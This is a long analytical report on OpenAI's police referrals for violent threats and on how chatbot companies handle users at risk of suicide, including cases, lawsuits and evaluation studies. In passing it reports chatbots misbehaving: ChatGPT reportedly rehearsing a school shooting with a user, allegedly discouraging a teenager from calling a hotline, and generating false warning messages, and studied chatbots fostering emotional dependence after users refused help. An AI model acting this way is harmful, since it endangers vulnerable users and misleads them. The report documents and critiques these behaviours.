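Looser criteria can also lead a company to make disclosures that fit less clearly within the legal exception for emergencies. Urgency is harder to justify when a user gives no time for the violence than when they say it will happen tomorrow morning. The company has a better defense if the reviewer records why waiting would be dangerous instead of only marking the case as high risk.

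### More than 200 referrals in three months

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI disclosed over 200 referrals for the third quarter, which would be more than 800 a year. That is at least 27 to 53 times the earlier range of 15 to 30. User growth explains little of the increase, since ChatGPT's weekly users grew only from about 800 million to 1.2 billion between October 2025 and September 2026. The rate per user rose perhaps 18 to 36 times.

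The comparison is rough because the older figure comes from anonymous sources and the two counts may not cover the same kinds of cases. Even so, a change this large almost certainly means that OpenAI now reports people it would not have reported in 2025, which seems to give the investigators much of what they wanted.

Police rarely start the process. In the first half of 2026, governments sent OpenAI 28 emergency requests for user data, about five a month, according to OpenAI's transparency page. The company made about 67 referrals a month in the third quarter. Police can ask for a user's chats only if something has already drawn their attention to that user, so in many cases they will not learn of a threat unless the company reports it.

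OpenAI did not say how many conversations the referrals came from, which countries received them, or how many led to arrests or charges, as Rijo points out. Without such figures, the count reveals nothing about accuracy. Four invented companies could each make 200 referrals:

| Real threats among the 200 referrals | Real threats the company did not refer | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
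| 160 | 40 | 80% | 80% |
| 160 | 1,440 | 80% | 10% |
| 20 | 5 | 10% | 80% |
| 20 | 180 | 10% | 10% |

The first company is doing well and the last is doing badly, but both could publish the same sentence about 200 referrals. Measuring precision requires knowing what happened after each report. Measuring sensitivity also requires estimating how many threats the company missed, which is harder. A company could roughly estimate this number by checking whether attackers in public reports had accounts, and by having outside threat assessors reread a sample of the cases it decided not to refer.

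OpenAI wrote that the referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news stories, about a stalking case in Florida and an arrest in Brazil. Police arrested the two men in May and June 2026, so both referrals came before the third quarter and neither can be among the 200 that OpenAI was describing.

More evidence may come in the Community Safety Report due in early 2027, which will cover July to December 2026. OpenAI plans a new edition every six months. Rijo notes that OpenAI promised "relevant data" and anonymized examples but did not commit to any particular measure. The most useful additions would be:

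- the number of conversations that people reviewed for violence, with the number referred
- what the police found in each case, such as a weapon, a victim who was already afraid, or nothing
- the number of referrals that police or courts later judged unfounded
- known acts of violence by users whom reviewers decided not to refer

### Ending chats and alerting parents

The October post also introduced measures that do not involve the police. Besides automatically ending chats fixated on violence, after which it may pause the account, OpenAI will give all users less detail about past mass attacks. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* reports that teenagers will also get less practical information about weapons and security systems, even if a question looks harmless.

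These measures fit the Texas case well. Software could have ended his role-play without determining whether he meant it, and ChatGPT would not have spent hours rehearsing a school shooting with him. Mistakes would also do less harm, since losing a chat would only annoy a novelist, while a police visit may frighten them or worse. But ending a chat doesn't warn anyone, and a user who is repeatedly cut off may open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did, or use a different chatbot.

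A company could also count the endings toward an account's total flags, so that several in one week move the account up the review queue before the software pauses it.

When the user is a teenager, a company can also alert a parent, which is an option between calling the police and doing nothing. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their child's account over violence, and it is working on a similar alert for pauses, Constantin reports. The Tumbler Ridge shooter had told ChatGPT she was a minor. If the July rule had existed in June 2025 and her mother had linked their accounts, OpenAI would have alerted her mother when it banned the shooter. No one can know whether that would have helped, and many parents never link their accounts.

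### What two referrals led to

The Florida man, then 25, began telling ChatGPT in March 2026 that he wanted to kill his former girlfriend. He described where he would wait for her and wrote that he would do it "by the end of this month". OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed his messages to the Palm Beach County sheriff's office in May, according to International Business Times UK's *'If I Can't Have Her, Nobody Can'*. A deputy who read them saw "rehearsal and planning" rather than emotional outbursts.

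Deputies then visited the woman. She said she had broken up with him by phone because she was afraid of how he would react, and that he had kept contacting her from different numbers after she blocked him. She gave them screenshots of threatening messages. A referral is most useful when it leads to information like this. OpenAI had only one side of the story, and the police got the woman's account and evidence that did not depend on the chatbot.

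He pleaded guilty in August to aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and illegal use of a phone. The judge withheld a formal finding of guilt and gave him eight years of probation, with two years of electronic monitoring and an order to stay away from her. She agreed to the terms. His lawyer says he is not violent, was going through a mental-health episode and owned no guns, although he had told ChatGPT that he did. The plea does not establish whether he would have killed her.

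The referral may have been slow. NDTV's *Ex-Goldman Sachs Analyst Told ChatGPT He Wanted To Kill His Ex-Girlfriend* reports that the FBI alerted the sheriff's office six days before the arrest and handed over two months of chats. If the suspect set his deadline in March, it had passed weeks before local officers heard of him. It is unclear how much of the delay occurred at OpenAI and how much at the FBI.

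Police in Brazil had even less time. A 36-year-old farmer in the state of Espírito Santo had written to ChatGPT for about two months about killing his eight-year-old son, attacking others and dying himself. In June, Correio Braziliense (2026) reported that OpenAI had told the FBI, which alerted Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The ministry's cybercrime unit sent the file to the state police, who arrested him three days later, on June 19. Brenno Andrade, who heads the state's cybercrime police, said officers prioritized the case because the man allegedly planned to kill his son by the 20th. These details appear in *ChatGPT'ye oğlunu öldürmek istediğini söyledi ve tutuklandı*, a Turkish version of reporting by BBC News Brasil.

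Andrade said that officers confirmed everything the platform had reported when they arrived, but that seems premature. They found a knotted rope, which may support the part of the report about suicide, and four bottles of unidentified substances, which are weak evidence on a farm. They were still waiting for laboratory results and were examining the user's phone to find out whether he had contacted a hired killer, as he had claimed in the chats.

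A court released him on August 13, after 54 days in custody, because the investigation had taken too long. It required him to wear an electronic monitor and banned him from contacting his son or the boy's mother. Prosecutors had not charged him by the time of the September reports. He denies that he meant to hurt his son, and his lawyer, Pedro Paulo Pessi, says his client was talking nonsense to a chatbot. Brazilian law normally punishes a crime only once someone has begun to carry it out, and the defense says he never did.

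The evidence available so far does not show whether the farmer was serious. The referral may have saved a child's life, or it may have put a man in custody for almost two months over things he typed but did not mean. That makes this a strange case for OpenAI to present as a disrupted plot.

The two men had something in common that makes them poor tests of the new criteria:

| User | Target | Means | Timing | OpenAI's decision |
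|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee student | A school | Not reported | Not reported | Told the police |
| Texas student | His own school | Photographs with a gun | None reported | No report |
| Tumbler Ridge shooter, first account | Reportedly a mall | Allegedly guns | None reported | Ban, no report |
| Florida man | His former girlfriend | Said he had guns | By the end of the month | Told the FBI |
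| Brazilian farmer | His son | Several, according to police | Allegedly by June 20 | Told the FBI |

Both men had apparently stated a target, a means and a time, so a rule that required all three would have covered their cases too. The new flexibility makes a difference only in cases like those in the second and third rows, and OpenAI has published no example of one.

### Police got only half of each conversation

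In both cases OpenAI sent the police the user's messages without ChatGPT's replies. Maíra Fernandes, a Brazilian criminal lawyer, says investigators need the whole exchange to judge whether the chatbot was only answering or was steering the conversation, according to Yeniçağ's *Oğlunun canına kıyacaktı*. OpenAI did not explain the omission to BBC News Brasil.

Her objection is strong. If a user writes "yes, do that" after ChatGPT has proposed the next step in a story, his messages alone look like planning, though the full exchange may look like a game. In the Texas case, ChatGPT had reportedly supplied much of the scenario. ChatGPT's replies could also make a user look worse, for example if he had ignored repeated attempts to calm him down. Either way, an officer who hasn't seen the replies may misjudge the danger.

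OpenAI may have wanted to disclose as little as possible, which is usually good privacy practice. It also has an interest in keeping ChatGPT's replies out of police files, because many of the lawsuits against it are about what ChatGPT wrote. There is no evidence that it left the replies out for this reason. But sending both sides of the conversation would take the company almost no effort and would remove the suspicion that it was protecting itself.

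### Mistaken visits and the civil-liberties objection

A case in France shows how hard it can be to tell whether a report was a mistake. A 37-year-old man in Strasbourg asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent, according to Particle News' *fbi flag of chatgpt threat leads to raid arrest in strasbourg*, a short summary of news reports. The FBI alerted the French authorities, and an elite police unit arrested him on April 3, 2026. Officers found no weapon. Prosecutors dropped the case because he had done nothing except ask a chatbot questions. The FBI probably learned of the exchange from OpenAI, though that is unconfirmed.

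The man had a history of psychiatric problems, and the authorities hospitalized him against his will after holding him in custody. A raid is a dangerous way to reach someone who is ill, even if this one may have led him to treatment he needed. An armed team that expects a gunman may misread a sudden movement, and the person may have no idea why they have come. Even a report about a child can bring a very harsh response, as it did for the 13-year-old in Tennessee whom police arrested over a joke.

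Specialists in digital law warn against basing investigations on algorithms' conclusions about people. They want clear rules that allow intervention only when a threat is direct and concrete, according to LBCI's *عرضتُ 50 ألفاً ليقتله... محادثة مع ChatGPT تكشف والد حاول قتل طفله*. In Brazil and France, the state detained men for writing things that may not have been crimes. A company that reports such messages gives the police its users' private thoughts without a judge having approved a search.

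Human review solves only part of this problem. A trained reviewer can correct the software's mistakes, but the reviewer works for the company and applies a standard the company wrote. Nobody outside the company checks the decision before the police receive the file, and users can't challenge a report they never learn about.

However, the stricter rule's demand for direct and concrete threats is close to the standard OpenAI applied in June 2025, which the Tumbler Ridge account did not meet. Anyone choosing between the rules should accept that a strict one will sometimes miss a killer whose messages worried the people who read them, and that a looser one will lead to more cases like the one in Strasbourg.

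Better procedures could ease the conflict but not remove it. When the messages suggest illness more than planning, a company could ask for a welfare check by officers trained in mental health. Its report could state what it does not know, such as whether the user owns a gun. It could also tell the user about the report once the danger has passed, rather than never. These steps would not help much if the police treated every report as an emergency.

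### The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge and in Florida

The families of seven people whom the shooter killed or injured sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026. Thirty more suits followed in September, and British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed them on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). By September 18 the company had filed dozens of motions to dismiss (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

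OpenAI argues that the families' cases should be heard in British Columbia. Gulf News notes that a Canadian court would probably award much less money. The province also wants to litigate in California. It filed its own suit in San Francisco on September 21 with the Tumbler Ridge school district, and its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that "the decision not to report happened in California".

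British Columbia's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges negligence, a defective product, and "aiding and abetting a mass shooting". The province wants a court order to prevent a repetition and wants OpenAI to pay for a new school, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. Its central claim is that one phone call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack.

Negligence seems the easiest of the three to connect to the flag, because employees had read the conversations and the company now says it would report them. The plaintiffs may not be able to use the company's statement freely, since US federal courts generally don't allow later safety improvements as proof of earlier negligence. They also have to show that a call to the police would have changed something over the following eight months.

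Aiding and abetting normally requires that the defendant knew about the wrongdoing and helped with it. OpenAI's employees knew about the first account. Some of the help that Mother Jones describes came through the second account, which the company says it had not detected. Unless the logs show that ChatGPT also helped on the first account, the plaintiffs may struggle to prove that OpenAI knew about the wrongdoing while ChatGPT was helping with it.

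The families also allege that OpenAI stayed silent because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands". If a document from 2025 supports this, it would suggest that the company worried more about the number of similar cases than about the merits of this one. The quoted reason would also be an honest description of the problem. OpenAI now makes referrals at a pace of over 800 a year, which shows that it could handle far more than 30.

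On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the chat logs, rejecting OpenAI's arguments for secrecy, which cited the police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act. She said that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, CityNews reports. She left open whether the Act could ever cover chatbots. But if other courts also find that companies have not shown that it applies, companies will find it harder to cite the Act as a reason for not warning a relative or a possible victim.

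The parties must file versions of the complaints with few redactions on December 8. They must then agree on what to redact in the full logs and file a joint request two weeks later, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). In September, British Columbia's privacy commissioner, who is investigating how OpenAI used personal data to generate ChatGPT's replies, also ordered the company to hand over records. There appear to be no reports of a ruling on the motions to dismiss.

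In June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI and Altman. It alleges that they marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable, including for children, and failed to warn users of its dangers. According to The Indian Express, the eight states that sued in October make a similar argument and also allege that ChatGPT helps users plan violence such as mass shootings.

Florida's attorney general is separately criminally investigating OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where the accused gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice. Investigators will first need to know whether any software flagged him. No court appears to have ruled on the state's civil claims yet.

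## Acting on a reviewed risk of suicide

In August 2025, OpenAI said it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement" because conversations with ChatGPT are uniquely private, although it could report users who were planning to kill someone else. Under this policy, a reviewer who was certain that an adult user was about to die by suicide could not report the case to the police, even though US privacy law would have allowed it.

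### Whether the rule still holds

OpenAI probably still does not refer adults at risk of self-harm to the police, although it does not seem to have restated that policy. In April 2026 it wrote that it notifies the police of an imminent and credible risk "of harm to others". For users at risk of self-harm, it said that ChatGPT advises them to seek help, that some teenagers' parents receive alerts, and that it planned a trusted contact feature for adults. It did not mention referring these users to the police.

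OpenAI announced an exception for teenagers within weeks. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) wrote that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the parents and, if it could not reach them, would contact the authorities "in case of imminent harm". Two weeks later, OpenAI was still working out how and when to do this, according to the Swedish edition of its parental controls announcement, *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025). The Cyberbullying Research Center's summary of OpenAI's later plans for teen safety reports only that the company "may" contact emergency services.

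OpenAI's current guide for parents, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, does not mention such a call and tells parents to contact emergency services themselves. The exception may exist in internal procedures, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI has ever used it.

### The case for treating suicide differently

Altman compares talking to a chatbot with talking to a doctor or a lawyer, and wants the law to protect both equally. Some people tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Someone like her might write nothing if she expected the police to come, and ChatGPT then couldn't suggest help.

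The cases also differ morally, because a person planning a murder endangers someone who has not agreed to it, whereas a police visit to a suicidal person may hurt the person it is meant to help. OpenAI's argument that unannounced police visits can cause distress, which Mint reported in connection with violent users, applies at least as well to suicidal ones.

But Rottenberg's case also shows that secrecy can do harm, because nobody close to her knew enough to step in before she died. According to LAist, psychotherapists do not all have a duty to report self-harm, but they must intervene when a client is at immediate risk. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* therefore slightly overstates the duty when it says that a human therapist would have had to report the danger. Altman's comparison with doctors supports confidentiality with an exception for emergencies,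 but OpenAI does not make that exception for adults.

Privacy is a much better reason against calling the police than against having a person review the chat. A reviewer could have checked whether ChatGPT was making things worse, or sent the user a personal message, without telling anyone outside the company. Altman listed "threats to someone's life" among the risks that might go to human review.

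OpenAI's age cutoff of 18 is hard to defend in the most urgent cases. It puts safety ahead of privacy for a 17-year-old who seems to be attempting suicide, but not for an 18-year-old in the same danger. An adult has a stronger claim than a minor to decide who knows about their illness, but that claim is weakest when waiting for consent could mean that they die.

### What a company can do

A company has several options besides calling the police. This table lists them roughly from mildest to strongest.

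| Action | Who learns of the danger | How fast | How it can do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a hotline number | Nobody, unless the user calls | Seconds | The user may feel dismissed |
| Bring in a live counselor | A trained stranger | Minutes, if one is free | A long wait may put the user off |
| End the chat | Nobody | Seconds | The user may be left alone |
| Tell a parent | One parent | From under an hour to days in tests | The parent may be angry or abusive |
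| Tell a trusted contact | One adult the user chose | OpenAI aims to finish its review within an hour | The user may feel betrayed, or the contact may not see the notice |
| Send emergency services | Police or an ambulance crew | Minutes, if they know where the user is | Fear, forced hospitalization or injury |

### Hotline numbers and users who refuse them

A chatbot can show a hotline number at any hour and at almost no cost, but the user has to contact the hotline. Platformer notes that such messages are easy to ignore. Only a minority of people who see a crisis line when searching online about suicide call it, according to *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026).

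Their study tests what chatbots do when a user refuses outside help. The researchers ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies in September 2026. Each began with a simulated user disclosing suicidal thoughts, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

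All 17 chatbots recommended outside help, and they did so in the first reply in 99.7 percent of conversations. They differed widely in how long they continued to recommend it after the user refused. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped at the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals out of ten. Eight of the chatbots stopped after one refusal in at least half of their conversations.

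A model that keeps recommending outside help does not necessarily give good care. Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 0.7 percent of its replies after the subject changed. The four Claude models rarely recommended outside help again after a refusal, but they asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing. GPT-5.6 Luna came closer to doing both. It persisted through 8.17 refusals on average and asked about safety in 90.7 percent of its replies after the subject changed.

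Only 2 percent of the chatbot replies that urged outside help asked why the user was refusing it. The reason matters because someone who fears that a hotline will send the police needs a different answer from someone who called one last month and waited an hour.

Chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support. Newer versions were less persistent in recommending help than older ones in all five pairs that Nepal and colleagues could compare, and persistence fell by about half in the two OpenAI pairs. The researchers do not know why, and they leave open how persistent a chatbot should be. They tested the models without the features added in the consumer apps, so the results for Claude exclude the separate helpline banner that its users see.

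*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated 32,555 conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots, using scenarios written by clinicians. When the teenager declined outside help, more than 90 percent of the chatbots became worse at avoiding emotional dependence. Telling the chatbots that the user was a teenager and to focus on safety cut the overall failure rate from 43.3 to 24.9 percent. But in conversations where self-harm came up, chatbots still failed to respond to it properly about 75 percent of the time.

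The Carrier lawsuit describes a similar turning point. The plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT suggested a crisis hotline to her daughter Alice, then discouraged Alice from contacting one when she objected, according to The Executive Brief's *OpenAI faces wrongful death suit after ChatGPT allegedly discouraged hotline contact*. No court appears to have ruled on this allegation.

If the user has already turned down a hotline twice, showing the number a third time adds little. The reviewer should probably treat the refusals as a reason to move the case up the queue.

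### Live counselors and follow-up messages

If a counselor could join the chat, the user would not have to make a phone call. In August 2025, OpenAI was considering a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach through ChatGPT. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its work on safety systems, told Platformer about "exploratory work" on connecting users with mental health experts. The safeguards OpenAI described in April and May 2026 do not include such a network.

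Staffing would be difficult but possible. In the earlier staffing example, reviewers read 103,000 severe cases a week. If every user in those cases accepted a half-hour conversation, the company would need about 1,700 counselors, assuming each spends 30 hours a week talking to users. Many people would decline, so the real number would be lower. A crisis service could employ the counselors, but the company would have to pay for the extra capacity, or users would have to wait for the crisis service instead.

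Much lighter contact may also help. In 2001, Jerome Motto and Alan Bostrom published a trial of 843 people who had been hospitalized for depression or a suicidal crisis and then refused or dropped out of further care. Half received short letters, at least four a year for five years, that expressed concern and asked for nothing. Fewer people in that group died by suicide during the first two years, though the difference later faded.

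Barbara Stanley and colleagues (2018) studied patients who made a written safety plan in an emergency department and then received follow-up calls. About 3 percent showed suicidal behavior in the next six months, compared with 5 percent of patients who received usual care at similar hospitals. The study was not randomized, so other differences between the hospitals may explain part of the gap.

The letters are especially relevant because they went to people who had turned down help, like the users in the refusal study. A chatbot company could ask such a user for permission to send a message the next day. These messages might not work as well, because the letters came from a person who had met the patient, and an automatic message may feel like marketing. But they would be cheap, the company would not have to tell anyone else, and it could test them in a randomized trial within months. OpenAI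 does not describe any such messages among its safeguards.

### Ending the conversation

Among the plaintiffs, Gavalas asks for automatic shutdowns when Google's system flags self-harm content, and the Raines blame OpenAI because ChatGPT never ended a conversation with their son. Maria Raine told NBC News that ChatGPT "doesn't do anything" even though "it knows that ...", according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*.

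Their demand makes most sense when the chatbot is part of the danger. Both families allege that the chatbot encouraged suicide, which the companies dispute. If a chatbot is encouraging suicide, each further reply may make things worse, and adding a hotline number does not undo that harm.

The opposing view is that ending a chat with a suicidal person isolates them. For someone like Rottenberg, the chat may be the only place where they have spoken about their suicidal thoughts. A sudden end can feel like rejection, and the person may conclude that telling the truth was a mistake. Ending the chat also removes the company's best source of information about whether the danger is growing. No study seems to compare ending such chats with continuing them, and experts disagree even about single replies. Platformer reports that the physicians and psychologists who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI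 disagreed up to 29 percent of the time on whether an answer was desirable.

The two views conflict less if the company considers whether the danger comes from the chatbot or the user. Ending the chat does little good when a classifier flags only the user's messages. If it flags the chatbot's replies for encouraging suicide, the company should stop that model from answering, but another model can continue the conversation. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it was starting to send some conversations showing acute distress to reasoning models, which it found followed safety rules more consistently.

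Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan to end chats automatically as covering violence toward others but not suicide. Treating the two differently is easier to justify here than in human review, because a user who wants to rehearse an attack loses little that deserves protection when the chat ends.

### Alerts to parents

OpenAI introduced parental alerts in September 2025. They work like this:

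1. A parent or a teenager sends an invitation to link their accounts, and the other accepts it.
2. Alerts are on by default, but it may take a few hours before OpenAI can send any.
3. Software looks for signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm.
4. A small team of trained people reviews the case.
5. If they find signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message or push notification.
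6. The parent receives a brief description of the concern, without any of the conversation, and decides what to do.

OpenAI acknowledged that it would sometimes raise a false alarm, but said it was "better to act and alert a parent" than to stay silent. In the earlier threshold formula, this means treating a missed case as much worse than an unnecessary alert. In 2026, OpenAI added alerts about disordered eating.

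In tests by the Youth AI Safety Institute, more than a dozen new linked accounts produced no alerts. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that advises families about technology. The testers chatted for between five minutes and an hour on each account, according to the nonprofit's *ChatGPT for Teens*.

Longer tests did produce four alerts, from two accounts that testers had used for weeks. On the first account, child psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 of the 990 prompts called for a crisis resource. OpenAI sent two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis-level disclosure and the other three days after it. On the second account, which testers used after OpenAI launched a teen mode in August 2026, two alerts came within an hour of testing on those subjects. None of the alerts gave the time of the conversation that triggered it, so a parent could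 not tell whether the conversation had happened that evening or the week before.

Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a disclosure is. If that is right, the system would miss a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework and then writes about suicide for the first time. But two accounts are weak evidence. The new accounts were also on the free version, while the accounts that produced alerts seem to have been paid, which could also explain the difference.

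OpenAI objects that most of the tests may have ended before the alerts were active. The company said that linking accounts can take hours for reasons of security and scale, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. That would explain some of the missing alerts, but Common Sense Media says some of the accounts had been linked for more than three hours. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing what its software and reviewers did with each test account.

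Mental health apps made for teenagers did better in the same organization's tests, where explicit disclosures led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes. Those apps presumably have far fewer users, but they show that a fast alert is technically possible. A phone call is also harder to miss at night than an email.

The chatbot's own replies matter more when alerts are slow, and they may have become worse. Raj reports in *OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* that, among 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33 percent before the teen mode launched to 23 percent afterward. Referrals to a specific kind of professional fell from 68 to 58 percent. These rates are far below the 99.7 percent in the refusal study, probably because the prompts covered many conditions, such as eating disorders, while every conversation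 in the refusal study began with a plain statement about suicide or wanting to die. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of tests, so the teen mode may not have caused the declines.

Alerting a parent can also do harm. One teenager invented by the testers lived with an abusive father and warned ChatGPT that he would hurt her if he found out. A reviewer who reads that should look for another adult to alert, but each teenager can link to only one parent or guardian. Mock and colleagues note that adolescents often fear that confiding in a health provider will lead to a call to their parents. The same fear may stop them from confiding in a chatbot.

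California's Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, requires crisis referrals, parental alerts and age checks. It takes effect in July 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). Common Sense Media sponsored the bill and OpenAI endorsed it.

### Trusted contacts for adults

Adults have had a comparable option since May 2026. The steps come from OpenAI's announcement and a later help page, OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*:

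1. The user names one adult in the settings and gives that person's email address and, if possible, a phone number.
2. The person receives an invitation explaining the role and has one week to accept. If they do not, the feature stays off.
3. If software later detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also suggests ways for the user to start that conversation themselves.
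4. Trained reviewers read the conversation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a short notice by email, text message, WhatsApp or the ChatGPT app. It says that suicide came up in a worrying way and asks them to check in, without including any of the chat.

Warning the user in the third step respects their choice and may lead them to call the contact before OpenAI does. It also means that someone who does not want to be stopped has time to leave the chat or remove the contact. OpenAI does not say whether a notice still goes out if the user removes the contact during the review.

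The warning can help establish afterward whether a person reviewed a case. OpenAI says that a conversation will not go to human review if the user gets no warning. If an enrolled user's transcript contains no warning, that is therefore good evidence that no reviewer read it under this scheme. A warning in the transcript is weaker evidence that someone did, because ChatGPT has generated false messages of this kind before.

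OpenAI also seems to have narrowed the feature. Its description in May referred to conversations about self-harm, but the help page refers only to suicide. If the wording reflects a change in practice, a user who injures themselves without wanting to die might no longer set off a notice.

The notice leaves out everything that would help the contact judge how urgent the situation is. A sister who reads that suicide "came up" does not know whether to phone tomorrow or drive over now. OpenAI withholds these details to protect privacy, and many users would refuse to sign up if their chats went to relatives. But it could let users choose in advance to share a little more, such as whether the reviewer thinks the danger is immediate.

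### People whom the alerts miss

Both kinds of alert depend on a choice made before the crisis. The main gaps are:

- **Adults who name nobody.** The people most alone are probably the least likely to have someone to name. The feature is also hard to find, and setting it up may be difficult for someone already in crisis, according to Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*.
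- **Teenagers with no linked parent.** Common Sense Media says parental controls fail to help most families because people do not understand or adopt them. A teenager can also unlink the accounts at any time, though the parent is told.
- **People using ChatGPT another way.** A teenager can open a second account or use ChatGPT without logging in, Consumer Reports points out.
- **Users of work and school accounts.** OpenAI does not offer trusted contacts in its business, enterprise and education workspaces.
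- **Teenagers who turn 18.** The link to the parent ends and the alerts stop. Unless the new adult names a trusted contact, nobody takes the parent's place.

OpenAI has not said whether anyone reviews a suicidal adult's conversations if that person has no trusted contact. Its public descriptions of human review for adults' self-harm all concern the trusted contact feature, so it may well be that no one does. In that case, most of the gap the lawsuits complain about would remain for adults who have not set up a contact.

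OpenAI could encourage more users to set up a trusted contact by having ChatGPT offer to do it in the chat when they first mention suicidal thoughts. Some would refuse, but they would know the option exists. OpenAI could also remind every adult user of the feature once a year, which would reach people before a crisis.

### Sending emergency services

Calling emergency services is the only listed option that can physically reach a person who won't ask for help, but it also has the greatest potential for harm.

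Crisis lines have more experience with this decision than chatbot companies. Madelyn Gould and colleagues (2016) studied 491 calls to a US suicide hotline from people at imminent risk. Counselors won the caller's cooperation in about three-quarters of the calls and sent emergency services without it in about a quarter. The study relied on the counselors' own reports, but it suggests that a skilled person can often avoid a forced rescue by talking to the caller first. A chatbot company that responds to a flag by contacting the police directly does so without anyone having tried this with the user.

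Police visits can end in injury or death. About one in five people shot dead by US police since 2015 had a known mental illness, by The Washington Post's count. That figure covers every kind of encounter, so it does not show how often welfare checks lead to injury or how often they save lives, and a company would need both rates to properly weigh whether to request one. Involuntary hospitalization can also be traumatic, as the school alerts in Florida suggested.

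Contacting the authorities also poses practical problems. ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned* reported that when Altman first raised the idea of calling the authorities about teenagers, it was unclear which authorities OpenAI would contact or what user information it would share. An account may include only an email address and a rough location. In the Brazilian case, the arrest came three days after the state police received the file, which was soon enough for a threat set for a later date but would be too late for someone who may die within the hour. A company that wanted to send help to suicidal users would need a direct line to local dispatchers, as Facebook had for its users in many countries.

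A narrow rule would avoid most of the harm. A reviewer could call for help only if an attempt seemed to be under way or about to start, the user had refused or stopped answering, no parent or contact could be reached in time, and the company knew roughly where the user was. The reviewer could ask for an ambulance, or for a mental health crisis team where one exists. Very few cases would meet all these conditions, so the rule would give up little of the privacy Altman wants to protect. He already accepts most of this reasoning for teenagers. Fox News quotes him as calling it "very reasonable" to alert the authorities when a young person is seriously talking about suicide and the company can't reach the parents.

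### What other companies do

OpenAI is unusual in having published so much about whom it will tell. The other large companies describe mostly automatic responses.

| Company | What the user sees | Whom the company may tell |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hotline numbers and more careful replies | A linked parent or a trusted contact |
| Anthropic | A banner with helplines | Nobody, as a result of the banner |
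| Google | Hotline referrals from Gemini | Nobody named in its answer to the Gavalas suit |
| Meta | Support options on worrying Facebook posts | Parents, about some Instagram searches; local authorities, about some Facebook users |
| Character.AI | A pop-up with a crisis line | Parents get reports on use, not on crises |

Since February 2026, Meta has alerted parents when a teenager repeatedly searches Instagram for terms about suicide or self-harm, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI to alert 'Trusted Contact' if it detects potential self-harm risk*. A search reveals less about a person's state of mind than a long conversation does. Character.AI introduced parental controls in March 2025, six months before OpenAI did. They send parents a weekly summary of how long a teenager used the app and with which characters, so a parent might notice heavy use but not a suicidal message. In November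 2025, the company stopped offering open-ended chats to minors, which protects them from its chatbots but does not help anyone notice that they are in danger.

All of these responses depend on the software recognizing that something is wrong. Common Sense Media (2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI in November 2025 and found that they had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide but consistently failed to recognize other mental health conditions common among young people. A teenager whose psychosis or eating disorder is becoming dangerous may never mention suicide.

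A company with a thin public policy may do more than it discloses. Five of the six companies whose documents Cheon and colleagues compared have left themselves free to send self-harm conversations to the police, and some may have done so without announcing it. But their users can't know what to expect. A ChatGPT user can at least find out before confiding in the chatbot that OpenAI may notify a contact they chose, and can decide whether to name one.
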